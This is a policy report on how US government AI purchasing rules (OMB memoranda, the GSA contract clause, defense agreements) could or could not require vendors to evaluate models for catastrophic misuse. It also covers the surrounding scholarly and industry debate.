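# Government purchasing rules as a source of demand for AI risk assessment

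## How governments buy AI and what a contract can require of a vendor

In government procurement of AI, civilian agencies, armed forces and other public bodies buy AI models and products built on them. Companies develop nearly all of the most capable models, so a government that wants to use one generally has to buy it, and can attach conditions to the purchase. A purchase condition is anything a vendor must do, disclose or accept to win or keep a government contract. It may require the vendor to test a model, document its risks, or maintain safeguards, meaning the trained refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help. It may also require the vendor to drop restrictions that it places on other customers.

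Purchasing is appealing as a policy tool partly because it needs no new AI law, as Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari point out in the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of leading AI companies, describes purchasing policy as a possible middle ground between industry-wide mandates and government inaction. How much purchasing can improve safety depends on which risks the contract conditions cover. The gravest is catastrophic misuse, in which someone uses a model to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, chiefly through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or large cyberattacks. Developers assess that risk with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test how much a model could help someone cause such harm.

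### One purchase from start to finish

US agencies typically buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) divides a purchase into phases before, during and after the contract award. Suppose a benefits agency wants a chatbot to help its staff draft letters.

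The agency first works out what it needs and issues a solicitation, the document that invites vendors to make offers. Conditions are easiest to add at this stage because every bidder can include their cost in its offer. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues binding memoranda to federal agencies. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) directs agencies to request certain documents at this stage whenever they buy a large language model, the kind of AI that generates text. These include the vendor's acceptable use policy, which states what customers may and may not do with the product, and a model, system or data card. A system card is a developer's published document on a model's training, evaluations, risks and mitigations.

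Next the agency evaluates the offers against factors it announced in the solicitation. It can make a condition one of these factors, for example by giving more credit to a vendor with better evidence of testing. But the agency needs people who can judge that evidence. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that they struggled to write effective evaluation factors for a claims-processing system because they lacked technical expertise. Agencies can also try products first. Officials running Maven, a defense program that picks out potential targets in imagery, gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones.

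The contract fixes the terms when it is awarded, and the vendor's standard commercial agreement may contradict what the agency wants. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, has a new AI clause that takes precedence in such conflicts, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

An AI model can change while the vendor is performing the contract, because developers keep updating it. Conditions for this phase therefore mostly concern notice of changes, repeat testing and access for the buyer's own testers. If the contract contains an option to extend, the agency has another chance to add conditions at renewal, and OMB tells agencies to add its requirements to existing contracts, where practicable, before they exercise such an option.

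Finally, a government can terminate a contract for default, when the vendor has breached it, or for convenience, when the government no longer wants the product. To support termination for default, OMB advises agencies to label its documentation requirements as material to eligibility and payment. The procurement scholar Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the relationship is lopsided under the FAR, since a contractor that disagrees with the government must usually keep performing and seek money afterwards.

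An agency's early decisions in a purchase can limit what it can later require of the vendor. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. A new contract would have taken too long to meet its deadlines, so FEMA used an existing one, whose terms limited what it could ask about AI. Officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not require the vendor to do testing after the award. FEMA has since retired the tool.

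### Ready-made contracts, flexible agreements and middlemen

FEMA's shortcut is common. GSA maintains Schedule contracts, which are catalogs of products from preapproved vendors at negotiated prices, and an agency can order from them instead of starting from scratch. The Schedule contract's conditions then apply to the order. That hurts a buyer with unusual needs, but it also lets GSA write a clause once and have it apply to every agency that orders. GSA set November 6, 2026, as the date to add its AI clause to the Schedule contracts, according to Wiley.

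GSA could move quickly because it issued the clause as a class deviation, an agency's authorized departure from its standing purchasing regulations. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's (FAR) *Class deviations* lets the heads of most civilian agencies, or their designees, authorize departures from the FAR itself. It directs an agency that will need a departure permanently to propose revising the FAR. GSA (2026) follows the same order in its memo on changes to its own regulations, with the deviation first and formal rulemaking, including public comment, later. Until the rulemaking is complete, GSA can rescind the clause about as easily as it issued it.

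The Defense Department can also use other transaction agreements, which are more flexible and lie outside the FAR. The parties start from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper", and contracting officials choose the terms they think protect the government. The agreements are meant to attract companies that find ordinary government terms too costly or slow. Congress first allowed them for research and later extended them to prototypes and production, and a successful prototype can lead to a production award without a new competition. The department committed $1.8 billion through these agreements in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal year 2024. Since July 2025 it has also used them for deals with leading AI companies. The agreements have no default clauses, so a vendor has a duty to test its model only if the parties negotiate one. Tillipman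 notes that even the procedure for settling disputes is negotiable.

Many defense and intelligence purchases are also exempt from the civilian AI rules because the product will run in a national security system. The statutory definition, reproduced in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *national security system*, covers government information systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and other work critical to military or intelligence missions, along with systems that hold classified information. It excludes routine business applications such as payroll. OMB's documentation rules can therefore apply to an AI assistant in an army payroll office but not to a targeting system, although OMB encourages agencies to apply them to national security systems where practicable.

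The company that signs the contract often did not build the model. It may be a reseller that sells access to another company's product, or an integrator that builds the model into a larger system. OMB acknowledges that how much an agency can learn in these cases depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate through the intermediary. The legal remedy is flowdown, which requires the main contractor to pass a clause on to its subcontractors. GSA limits flowdown of its AI clause to subcontractors that handle government data. This limit makes sense for protecting data but is less suited to addressing misuse. The developer is usually the company best placed to run a dangerous-capability evaluation, but it could fall outside the clause if it licenses its model to an integrator and never handles the agency's data.

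The push toward commercial buying makes all of this harder. Executive orders in 2025 directed agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable, with fewer special terms. In a separate law-school paper, Tillipman (2026) argues that the more consequential failure is the government's inability to secure adequate transparency, audit rights and safeguards when it buys AI through commercial channels.

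### Five kinds of condition and four classes of harm

Purchase conditions on AI fall into five kinds. The examples for testing, safeguards and exclusion come from the GSA clause, which Will (2026) described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* when the clause was released.

| Kind of condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The vendor supplies its acceptable use policy and a model card with its offer (OMB). |
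| Testing | The vendor accepts automated government tests of the model for bias, truthfulness and safety (Will). |
| Safeguards | The vendor reports within seven days any material change that weakens the model's guardrails (Will). |
| Rights of use | An any-lawful-use term lets the government use a model for every lawful purpose, whatever the vendor's acceptable use policy (Tillipman). |
| Exclusion of suppliers | The vendor must meet requirements on the foreign control of the model (Will). |

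In the safeguards example, a vendor that loosens its guardrails has to report the change but does not have to restore them, although the government may respond by suspending use of the model.

Any of these kinds can address any of four classes of harm. Reliability covers wrong answers and performance that decays over time. Bias covers outputs slanted against a group of people or toward a political view. Security covers leaks of the buyer's data and intrusions into its systems. The fourth class, catastrophic misuse, can seem better covered than it is because contracts use familiar terms for it to address other harms. "Security" in a contract usually means keeping attackers out of the agency's network, not preventing criminals from using a model to mount cyberattacks on others. Similarly, red teaming, which is adversarial testing of a model, is a standard way to look for dangerous capabilities,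 but OMB's list of further information that an agency may request includes it as protection against biased output.

Much contract text concerns none of these harms. Kim and Kesari analyzed thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. They classed 77 percent of the provisions as boilerplate and 3.0 percent as cybersecurity provisions.

A duty to assess a risk also differs from a duty to reduce it. A vendor might test whether its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, find that it can, and send the buyer the result. This would fulfill a duty to assess but leave the model as dangerous as before. Another contract might require a filter against such requests without requiring anyone to measure whether it works. A term that permits any lawful use can remove a safeguard for one customer without changing the developer's testing program. Evidence that a condition changed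 a vendor's safeguards therefore does not show that it changed the vendor's assessments, or vice versa.

### From a clause to a risk assessment

For a purchase condition to bring about an assessment that would not otherwise exist, five things have to be true at once.

1. The clause names the risk. The Defense Department funded Maven at first without well-defined written requirements, and officials told GAO that they later could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. A buyer whose contract is silent about biological weapons will have similar trouble demanding an evaluation for them.
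2. The buyer checks. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed reported limited access to experts and difficulty in choosing test methods, and NIST officials added that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet. A buyer need not rerun every evaluation. It could inspect the evidence or rely on another body's results, but somebody has to look.
3. Failure costs the vendor something, such as a payment, the contract or a place on a list of approved suppliers. An agency that has come to depend on a model will hesitate to switch it off, and a vendor can work that out.
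4. The sale is worth the cost of complying. A vendor can decline to bid. It can also build a separate version for government customers, which may be perfectly adequate for reliability or data security and do nothing about misuse of the version that everyone else can buy.
5. The work would not have happened anyway. OMB describes the acceptable use policy as a document that the developer typically drafts, so a request for it mostly collects paper that already exists. Such a request might still matter later, if a developer wanted to stop publishing and found that it could not do so without losing government business.

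A heavy penalty has little effect if nobody checks whether the vendor has complied with the clause, and a buyer who carefully checks a clause about political bias learns nothing about nerve-agent risks. The fifth link is the hardest for outsiders to establish because they would need to know what the vendor would have done without the contract.

### The buyer's own risk and everyone else's

Beyond these practical obstacles, an ordinary buyer has little reason to pay to prevent a harm that its own use of the model did not create and that falls mostly on third parties. If the benefits agency's chatbot invents a rule or leaks files, the agency has to correct the wrong letters it sent or answer for the breach. But if a stranger with an ordinary consumer account uses the same underlying model to plan an attack with a pathogen, the agency's own work continues as before.

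Even where the harm falls on the customer, the market may deliver too little safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI developer that sells to several competing firms. Safety accidents, such as bad advice to a customer, raise a firm's cost per unit of output, and training the AI on more safety data reduces that added cost. Firms therefore value safety, and competition generally pushes them to invest more in it than would maximize the industry's profit. The developer may still underinvest because it is not fully compensated for the gains its safety work creates.

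Tsoy expressly leaves catastrophic risks out of the model. If the formula is applied to misuse by another customer, however, the buyer's *b* is close to zero, so the buyer has little reason to pay for a larger *n*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states more generally that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties.

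The reply is that a government differs from other buyers because the third parties who could be harmed are largely its own citizens. It pays for the hospitals, the emergency services and the army, and voters will hold it responsible for an attack no matter whose account the attacker used. Its responsibilities therefore include harms that fall outside one agency's budget, and it can act on them by writing one clause into thousands of orders. On this view, a contract clause requiring a dangerous-capability evaluation is a public safety policy.

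A government seems to have reason to want AI vendors to evaluate their models for misuse that could harm the public, but its agencies may not require this when they buy. The official who buys a chatbot has to consider the agency's own budget and mission, and an agency that insists on an expensive evaluation pays more for its chatbot while everyone else shares the benefit. Someone above the agency, such as Congress, the president or the Office of Management and Budget, would have to impose the requirement and accept the cost. A government can also pursue public safety without buying anything. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, already evaluates AI models, but its evaluations give vendors a commercial reason to care about misuse only if sales depend on the results.

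## Three views of what purchasing rules can do for AI safety

Scholars, advocacy groups and contractors disagree about whether government contracts are a good way to require AI risk assessments. Some think governments already have leverage as buyers and mostly fail to use it. Others think purchasing rules are a weak substitute for regulation, because the agencies that write the terms also want the product. The US administration wants contracts to secure good value, political neutrality and freedom of use, while many suppliers warn that more requirements will drive companies away.

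Much of the argument predates today's general-purpose models. It developed around tools that score reports of child abuse or predict where crimes will happen, and the main worry was unfair treatment of individuals. Only some of it applies to catastrophic misuse.

### Purchasing as a lever

Two lawyers, Coglianese and Lampmann (2021), make the basic case in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability*. They argue that contract terms require no new law and are flexible. A purchasing officer can fit them to the particular use and revise them as the technology changes, whereas a statute may need broad language that suits no particular agency well. The terms can also spread beyond government, because a vendor that has set up bias checks and documentation for the government may find it easier to work that way for every client. The Regulatory Review's *The Procurement Path to AI Governance* (2022)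 cites data encryption and energy-efficient building as fields where government contract standards nudged private companies to follow.

A buyer can also ask for information before it pays, while a regulator may need new legal powers to get the same documents. Governments have often failed to ask. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) describes a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed open-records requests about six algorithmic programs with 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied the algorithm and details of its development. Most of the government bodies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how to measure its success.

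Mulligan and Bamberger argue that design choices in the systems governments buy amount to public policy, and that lawmakers designed purchasing procedures for other ends, such as low prices and fair bidding. Wisconsin courts used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. When a defendant challenged it, the courts could not determine how it took account of gender, and the state had apparently left that decision to the vendor. Mulligan and Bamberger would have agencies adopt such systems as they adopt policies, with expert reasoning, a factual record and public participation. They do not conclude that better contracts are the answer, although their title can suggest it.

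Coglianese and Lampmann cite bid protests, in which a company challenges a flawed solicitation or award, as a way for vendors to hold the government to its rules. Mulligan and Bamberger identify a gap in this check, because the law generally lets only disappointed competitors bring these challenges. A rival might well protest if the winner skipped a dangerous-capability evaluation that the solicitation required, but would have little reason to protest that the solicitation never asked for one.

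Another limit is that Coglianese and Lampmann are mainly concerned with custom tools and mention mass-produced products only in passing (see their first footnote). A frontier model is closer to a mass-produced product, and an agency buying access to a model that millions of others use has much less room to tailor the terms. But if the agency does win a change to the underlying model, every other customer may get it too.

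Recent proposals are more specific. Kim and Kesari, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, found that 5.3 percent of the provisions in their sample of state AI contracts addressed transparency and 2.4 percent addressed fairness and accountability. They want standard clauses, closer review of riskier purchases, and a vendor fact sheet as a condition of award and renewal. States often buy jointly, with one state negotiating a contract that others adopt, so a clause, good or bad, could spread quickly. At the federal level, the Federation's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes standard AI safety thresholds for Defense Department purchases and tests that the department runs itself.

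Supporters also expect purchase conditions to last. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which concerns the Global South, argues that requiring independent evaluations in each major purchase creates demand for local evaluators and survives political cycles better than a standalone AI statute. Such conditions could plausibly prove lasting where purchasing officials keep reusing the same terms, but this is less plausible for a condition like GSA's AI clause, which the agency can rescind without a new law.

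Three proposals come closer to addressing catastrophic misuse. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) draws a parallel with the US Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) process, in which the maker of a medical device must show before selling it that it is as safe and effective as one already on the market. Governments could similarly ask AI companies to meet risk-assessment benchmarks in return for easier access to contracts. The paper concedes that this would require safety metrics that apply to all AI systems. The parallel is also imperfect because a device maker needs clearance to sell to anyone, while a purchasing condition affects only companies that want government contracts.

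*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that governments require audits before they buy AI services for sectors such as health and defense. Governments would specify the risks to examine, the level of assurance and the accreditation of the auditors. They would also require frontier AI companies to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks, which would give insurers a financial reason to examine those risks too. According to the paper, though, even strong purchasing rules would leave gaps, partly because some frontier developers do not sell to governments.

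The most direct proposal comes from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which urged the US administration in May 2026 to vet upcoming models from larger developers for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons development. A company would have to pass this review to be eligible for government contracts, according to Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026). The group's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends choosing developers rather than individual models for review, because a system's capabilities also depend on computing power and the software around the model.

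This design avoids many of the weaknesses of an ordinary clause. The official buying a chatbot would only have to check whether the developer was eligible, not judge a biology evaluation. The review would come before public release, so it would also cover models that consumers use.

Something similar could happen without Congress. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, examines a 2026 executive order that sets up a voluntary government process for evaluating frontier models. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an agency could give bidders extra credit for taking part and later require participation to win a contract. A main contractor could demand the same of a model developer that has never signed a government contract. FedRAMP, the federal program for authorizing cloud services, is a precedent. It began as OMB guidance, became a practical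 requirement for selling to agencies, and only later gained a statute.

Tillipman expects agencies to rely on a central evaluation because they generally cannot assess a leading model's cyber capabilities themselves, and because none wants to be responsible for choosing a model that causes a major incident. But Tillipman objects that the order's threshold for special handling would be classified, and proposes a public standard based at CAISI, with accredited outside assessors and a confidential annex for threat details.

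### Contracts as a weak substitute for regulation

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, has developed the most sustained case against relying on purchasing. He mainly criticises the United Kingdom, which decided in 2023 against new AI laws or a new AI regulator and left public bodies to buy AI responsibly using guidance. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he calls this policy a "regulatory hallucination", meaning an answer that is plausible, confident and wrong. He argues that the policy rests on two mistaken assumptions, which Orla Lynskey's review in Jotwell (2024) sets out.

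One view is that a purchasing office can discipline both the vendor and the department that will use the product. But in most organizations the purchasing office works for that department. To act as a gatekeeper it would have to overrule its own client, and procurement law gives it little help. Its influence also fades once the contract begins. *Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges* (Sanchez-Graells, 2024) points out that enforcement then usually falls to the unit that uses the technology. That unit may accept lower accuracy or waive a requirement to meet its targets.

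The other assumption is that the government makes the rules and the vendor follows them. Sanchez-Graells takes accuracy as an example. Everyone agrees that a public-sector AI system should be accurate, but no single figure, such as 90 percent, suits every use. Greater accuracy may reduce explainability or fairness, and some errors do far more damage than others. The buyer therefore has to choose a level of accuracy, how and over what period to measure it, and perhaps a limit on consecutive faults, and will probably have to revisit these choices. A buyer with weaker technical skills and less economic power than a large technology company is likely to take these requirements from industry standards or from the vendor, which then assesses its own compliance.

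The difficulty would be greater for catastrophic misuse. A buyer that wanted a model to be "safe against biological misuse" would have to decide which tasks to test, how skilled an attacker to assume, and how much help from the model is too much. Few purchasing offices could answer these questions, so the contract would probably use the developer's own thresholds.

Better training would solve only part of this. The University of Bristol's policy briefing based on the research, *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, notes that procurement rules limit how prescriptive a buyer can be about technology and require the buyer to consider alternatives. Hiring consultants to fill the skills gap brings further risks. The briefing recommends an independent authority that would certify industry standards before public buyers use them, write its own where no suitable ones exist, and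 license AI systems before public bodies deploy them.

A new authority could lack expertise or fall under industry's influence. Sanchez-Graells replies that most such objections apply equally to the scattered public buyers who are now supposed to do the same job. That is a fair answer for public services. His argument also gives good reasons to doubt contracts as a defense against catastrophic misuse, but the authority he proposes would oversee only AI that the public sector adopts. It would have no more say than a purchasing office over a consumer chatbot that no ministry had bought.

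Tillipman argues that a contract between the Pentagon and an AI company binds only the parties that signed it, and that they can rewrite it without public debate. The company may have a right to withdraw its product if the government breaks the terms, but by then the disputed use has already happened, and a military that depends on the product may not let the company withdraw it.

Tillipman is concerned here with limits on the government's own conduct, such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A duty to evaluate a model is different because the vendor owes it to the government, and according to the article on the executive order, contracting is much more effective at enlisting suppliers than at restraining the government. The two articles are consistent, because the features that make the government hard to restrain also make it a powerful customer.

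Some of the criticism still applies to a testing duty. The duty does not bind a developer without a government contract unless a contractor's flowdown terms extend it to that developer, and the government can waive it unilaterally. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns that officials' authority to waive requirements is outpacing their capacity for oversight, because retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the purchasing workforce.

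Some critics want to strengthen purchasing rules rather than replace them. Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that OMB's rules let vendors evaluate themselves and decide how much detail to document. Hickok recommends independent evaluation, impact assessments before purchase and public registers of the systems that agencies buy. More than 20 public purchasing professionals interviewed by Hickok all agreed that AI needs independent evaluation and that agencies should deal with its risks before deployment. Their agreement suggests that purchasing staff would welcome stronger rules, though it is not evidence that they could apply them.

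Supporters of purchasing rules can answer that central testers would make up for much of the expertise individual agencies lack. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* announces an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluations for USAi, GSA's platform for helping agencies adopt AI. But central testing would not remove the conflict of interest that worries Sanchez-Graells if each agency could still buy a model that tested badly. The eligibility rule from Americans for Responsible Innovation would take that decision away from the agency unless someone granted a waiver.

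### Value, neutrality and freedom of use

The US administration instead treats contracts as a way to get advanced AI into government. An OMB memorandum on AI purchasing tells agencies to state clear requirements that make it easy for vendors to offer state-of-the-art products. The Pentagon's AI strategy, a January 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, goes further, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also orders standard any-lawful-use terms in AI contracts within 180 days. On this reasoning, delay is itself a danger, and the law, rather than a company's policy, should limit what the government does with a model.

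Neutrality is the administration's other main aim. A 2025 executive order against what it calls "woke AI" requires agencies to buy models that meet principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that vendors face "pretty harsh" repercussions for selling the government a model that is not truth-seeking and accurate.

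Outside government, the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that purchasing rules make it difficult to adopt cutting-edge AI quickly, and that the government should get the same efficiency gains as private companies. The industry association TechNet views the existing system more favorably in its *Letter to the President* (2026), arguing that established federal procurement encourages competition among several domestic AI suppliers, which protects national defense from a single point of failure. If that is right, a purchasing condition that drives suppliers away can make the country less secure as well as raise prices.

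Contractors' associations explained how this might happen in their August 2026 comments on GSA's revised draft of its AI clause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) warns of a "chilling effect" on contractors' use of AI. Its best argument is that most contractors integrate or use another company's model, so they cannot guarantee that it is neutral or make its developer disclose how it works. Yet the draft would have made a contractor certify, within 30 days of the award, whether the model had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies. Giving the clause priority over commercial agreements makes the contractor liable for these things without giving it power over the developer. The coalition therefore asked GSA to protect contractors from liability when a developer refuses to cooperate.

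This objection is strong, and it also applies to misuse. A clause requiring a reseller to supply a dangerous-capability evaluation would work only if the developer already had the results or wanted the sale enough to produce them.

The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, focuses on uncertainty. Under the draft, the government could test a model for ideological bias with methods it did not have to disclose. If the vendor failed to correct a problem, the government could terminate the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the system. The draft set no minimum time for corrections. A company that cannot estimate the chance of losing a contract this way will either raise its price or not bid, and small companies with few lawyers are the most likely not to bid. The association accepts that publishing the exact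 tests would encourage companies to build models to pass them. It asks instead for a general description of the benchmarks, fixed when the contract is signed.

It also objects to a broad duty to report changes to a system, because modern software can change hundreds of times, sometimes automatically, and almost any change could affect performance. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), another contractors' association, asked GSA to phase in the requirements and said that the duties that would pass to developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were unworkable.

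These predictions come from organizations whose members would bear the costs, and contractors' past behavior gives some reason to discount them. In the article on the executive order, Tillipman observes that contractors rarely abandon the government as a customer and instead lobby, submit comments and sue over the terms. When the Pentagon created a cybersecurity certification for its contractors, industry pressure narrowed the program and delayed it for years, but it survived.

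The GSA clause has followed a similar course so far. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that GSA removed most references to the "unbiased AI principles" before issuing the clause. The data-management company Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but still thought that parts of the clause could make it harder for companies to take part in the public-sector market. Companies can evidently weaken a condition without leaving the market.

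None of the seven principal recommendations in the Association for Competitive Technology's comments concerns testing whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, so the comments are poor evidence that requiring such tests would deter suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic have given CAISI or its predecessor access to their models since 2024, and a contract that required what they already do would cost them little. It could cost a small company with a specialized model much more, which is one reason to limit the requirement to larger developers.

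Other critics argue that the administration's own aims can work against safety. GSA's first draft would have barred AI systems from refusing government requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called it "misguided, at best" to limit safeguards that a company thinks necessary. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, argues that vendors program many refusals because they do not trust the model to answer reliably, for instance on medical questions. Removing these refusals could make it harder to meet the draft's separate demand for truthful output.

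According to the same article, the best defense of a demanding clause is that lighter rules assume technical and contracting skills that most agencies do not have. Tillipman would build those skills instead. Hickok answers the complaint about burdens more bluntly, arguing that AI systems can contribute to wrongful arrests and wrongly end people's benefits, so checking them first is worth the time and money.

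### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how far a company should be able to limit what an elected government does with its product. But much of it depends on four questions of fact.

**What do the rules cover?** Coglianese and Lampmann's suggested terms cover privacy, bias, transparency, validation and cybersecurity. The case for using purchasing to prevent catastrophic misuse depends on somebody adding weapons and large cyberattacks to that list. If existing rules don't cover them, purchasing might still be a good tool, but governments would not yet be using it for this purpose.

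Sanchez-Graells predicts that vendors will assess themselves and that the departments using AI will neglect the requirements. Tillipman thinks agencies will come to rely on a central evaluator. Useful evidence on whether buyers check vendors' claims would include cases in which an agency tested those claims, or in which a test result led it to turn down a product it wanted.

Leading developers began sharing models with government evaluators for dangerous-capability evaluations under voluntary agreements. If they would continue without any contract at stake, making these evaluations a condition of purchase would matter mainly for a developer that has so far declined to take part but wants government business.

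**Federal buying power.** Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) describes the Defense Department as the federal government's biggest technology buyer and says that its contract requirements can spread beyond military systems. Tillipman's article on the GSA draft notes that federal contracts provide only a small fraction of leading AI companies' commercial revenue. Both can be true, because even a very large technology buyer may be a minor customer for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

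The more a developer depends on government sales, the stronger the supporters' case for purchasing rules and the weaker the contractors' objection. If a developer can easily do without those sales, a demanding clause may well drive it away, as the contractors warn, and will not change how it tests its models. If it needs them, it will probably complain and comply. Dependence may differ from one company to the next, so the same clause could change the behavior of a specialized defense contractor and have no effect on the developer whose model it uses.

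## What US civilian agencies must ask of AI vendors

OMB and GSA publish the rules that civilian agencies follow when they buy AI, so anyone can check which risks those rules direct vendors to assess. Since September 2024, OMB has issued three memoranda on buying AI and a companion memorandum on using it, and GSA has drafted, revised and issued a standard contract clause. Only the first memorandum on buying listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OMB rescinded it after about six months.

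### The 2024 memorandum and dangerous outputs

*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young 2024), usually called M-24-18, set the first government-wide rules for AI contracts. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, wrote the memorandum to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI and the Advancing American AI Act, which directs OMB to bring AI contracts into line with its guidance on how agencies use AI.

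Much of what M-24-18 required depended on how the agency planned to use the product. If the use could affect people's rights or safety, the agency had to obtain information about the system's performance and enough access and time to test it in real conditions. Where practicable, the contract also had to require the vendor to report serious incidents, such as loss of life or disruption of critical infrastructure, normally within 72 hours. This duty covered only the system the agency had bought, so the vendor would not have had to report a stranger's misuse of the same underlying model.

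An agency that buys a general chatbot for its whole staff cannot list the uses in advance, so Young set conditions on the model itself for these purchases. Vendors had to follow best practices to prevent "toxic, false, illegal, violent, or otherwise harmful content", for example by filtering training data, prompts and outputs. They also had to document their testing before and after release, the results of red teaming (including any by outsiders), and the steps they took to fix what they found. The agency was supposed to get enough detail to understand how the conclusions were reached and, if practicable, reproduce the results.

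Young then listed nine categories of risk for this documentation. The first was "Inclusion of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Information". Another, "Information Security Violations", is broad enough to cover help with hacking as well as leaks. The rest ranged from false answers to copyright violations. Agencies had to obtain red-teaming results, but Young only "encouraged" them to make the results cover the nine categories, so an agency could have accepted a report that covered abusive language but not weapons.

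Even an agency that followed the advice might not have received a dangerous-capability evaluation. A model can reproduce a textbook passage on nerve agents without giving anyone much help in making them, so a test for such passages would show whether the model produces sensitive information but not how much it would help an attacker. Still, an agency that included the biological category in its contract would have had grounds to reject documentation that omitted it.

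M-24-18 also let agencies count test documentation from the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, toward compliance. A developer that had let the Institute test its model could have reused the results when selling to agencies. No other provision in the civilian purchasing memoranda links the government's own safety testing to a sale as clearly.

M-24-18 applied to solicitations issued on or after March 23, 2025, 180 days after the memo's date, with earlier deadlines for uses affecting rights or safety. OMB rescinded it on April 3, less than two weeks later. That was too little time to show whether agencies would have asked for the weapons category or whether vendors would have supplied it.

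### What remained after April 2025

The replacement, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), is known as M-25-22. OMB issued it together with M-25-21, which governs how agencies use AI. OMB issued both the old and new purchasing memoranda under the same statute, which requires it to give agencies some guidance on AI contracts but leaves it a great deal of freedom over what that guidance covers.

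M-25-21 replaced the two older categories, uses affecting rights and uses affecting safety, with a single category, high-impact AI. Broadly, a use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Under M-25-22, an agency must identify a product's foreseeable uses while planning the purchase. If any is likely to be high-impact, the agency must tell vendors what documentation it will need, such as information for an AI Impact Assessment, and must write M-25-21's minimum risk practices into the contract.

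This test depends on how the agency uses a model, not on what the model can do. A model that helps decide disability claims may be high-impact, while the same model drafting press releases is not. Its ability to help someone make a pathogen does not affect the classification in either case.

M-25-22 applies terms on continuing tests more broadly than its predecessor, M-24-18, which reserved its most detailed ones for uses that affected rights or safety. OMB now tells agencies to include such terms in AI contracts generally, where applicable, and to test competing products before choosing one, as far as practicable. An agency that runs an independent evaluation must use data it has defined itself. The vendor should not have access to that data, because access would make it easier to prepare a model for the test.

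OMB wants test data to resemble the data in actual use as closely as possible. Such data would help an agency find out whether a chatbot writes accurate benefit letters, but not whether it could guide someone through growing a virus, because caseworkers don't send it such requests. An agency can therefore test thoroughly under M-25-22 without looking for catastrophic misuse.

M-25-22 drops the separate conditions for generative AI. Its main text doesn't require red-teaming results, list dangerous content or give the AI Safety Institute a role. It also drops the requirement to report serious AI incidents within 72 hours. OMB promised "playbooks" on several kinds of AI, including generative AI, but these were meant to help with market research, not to set contract terms.

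A smaller change affects what outsiders can learn. Under M-24-18, contracts for uses affecting rights or safety could not stop an agency from disclosing how it tested a product and what it found. M-25-22 protects only an agency's freedom to disclose a vendor's testing methods and results "internally". Another agency might benefit from a bad test result, but a researcher or journalist is less likely to see it.

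M-25-22's own contract terms apply to solicitations from September 30, 2025, again 180 days after issue.

### Truthfulness, neutrality and the model card

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It sets two Unbiased AI Principles for large language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers toward an ideology, and its developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

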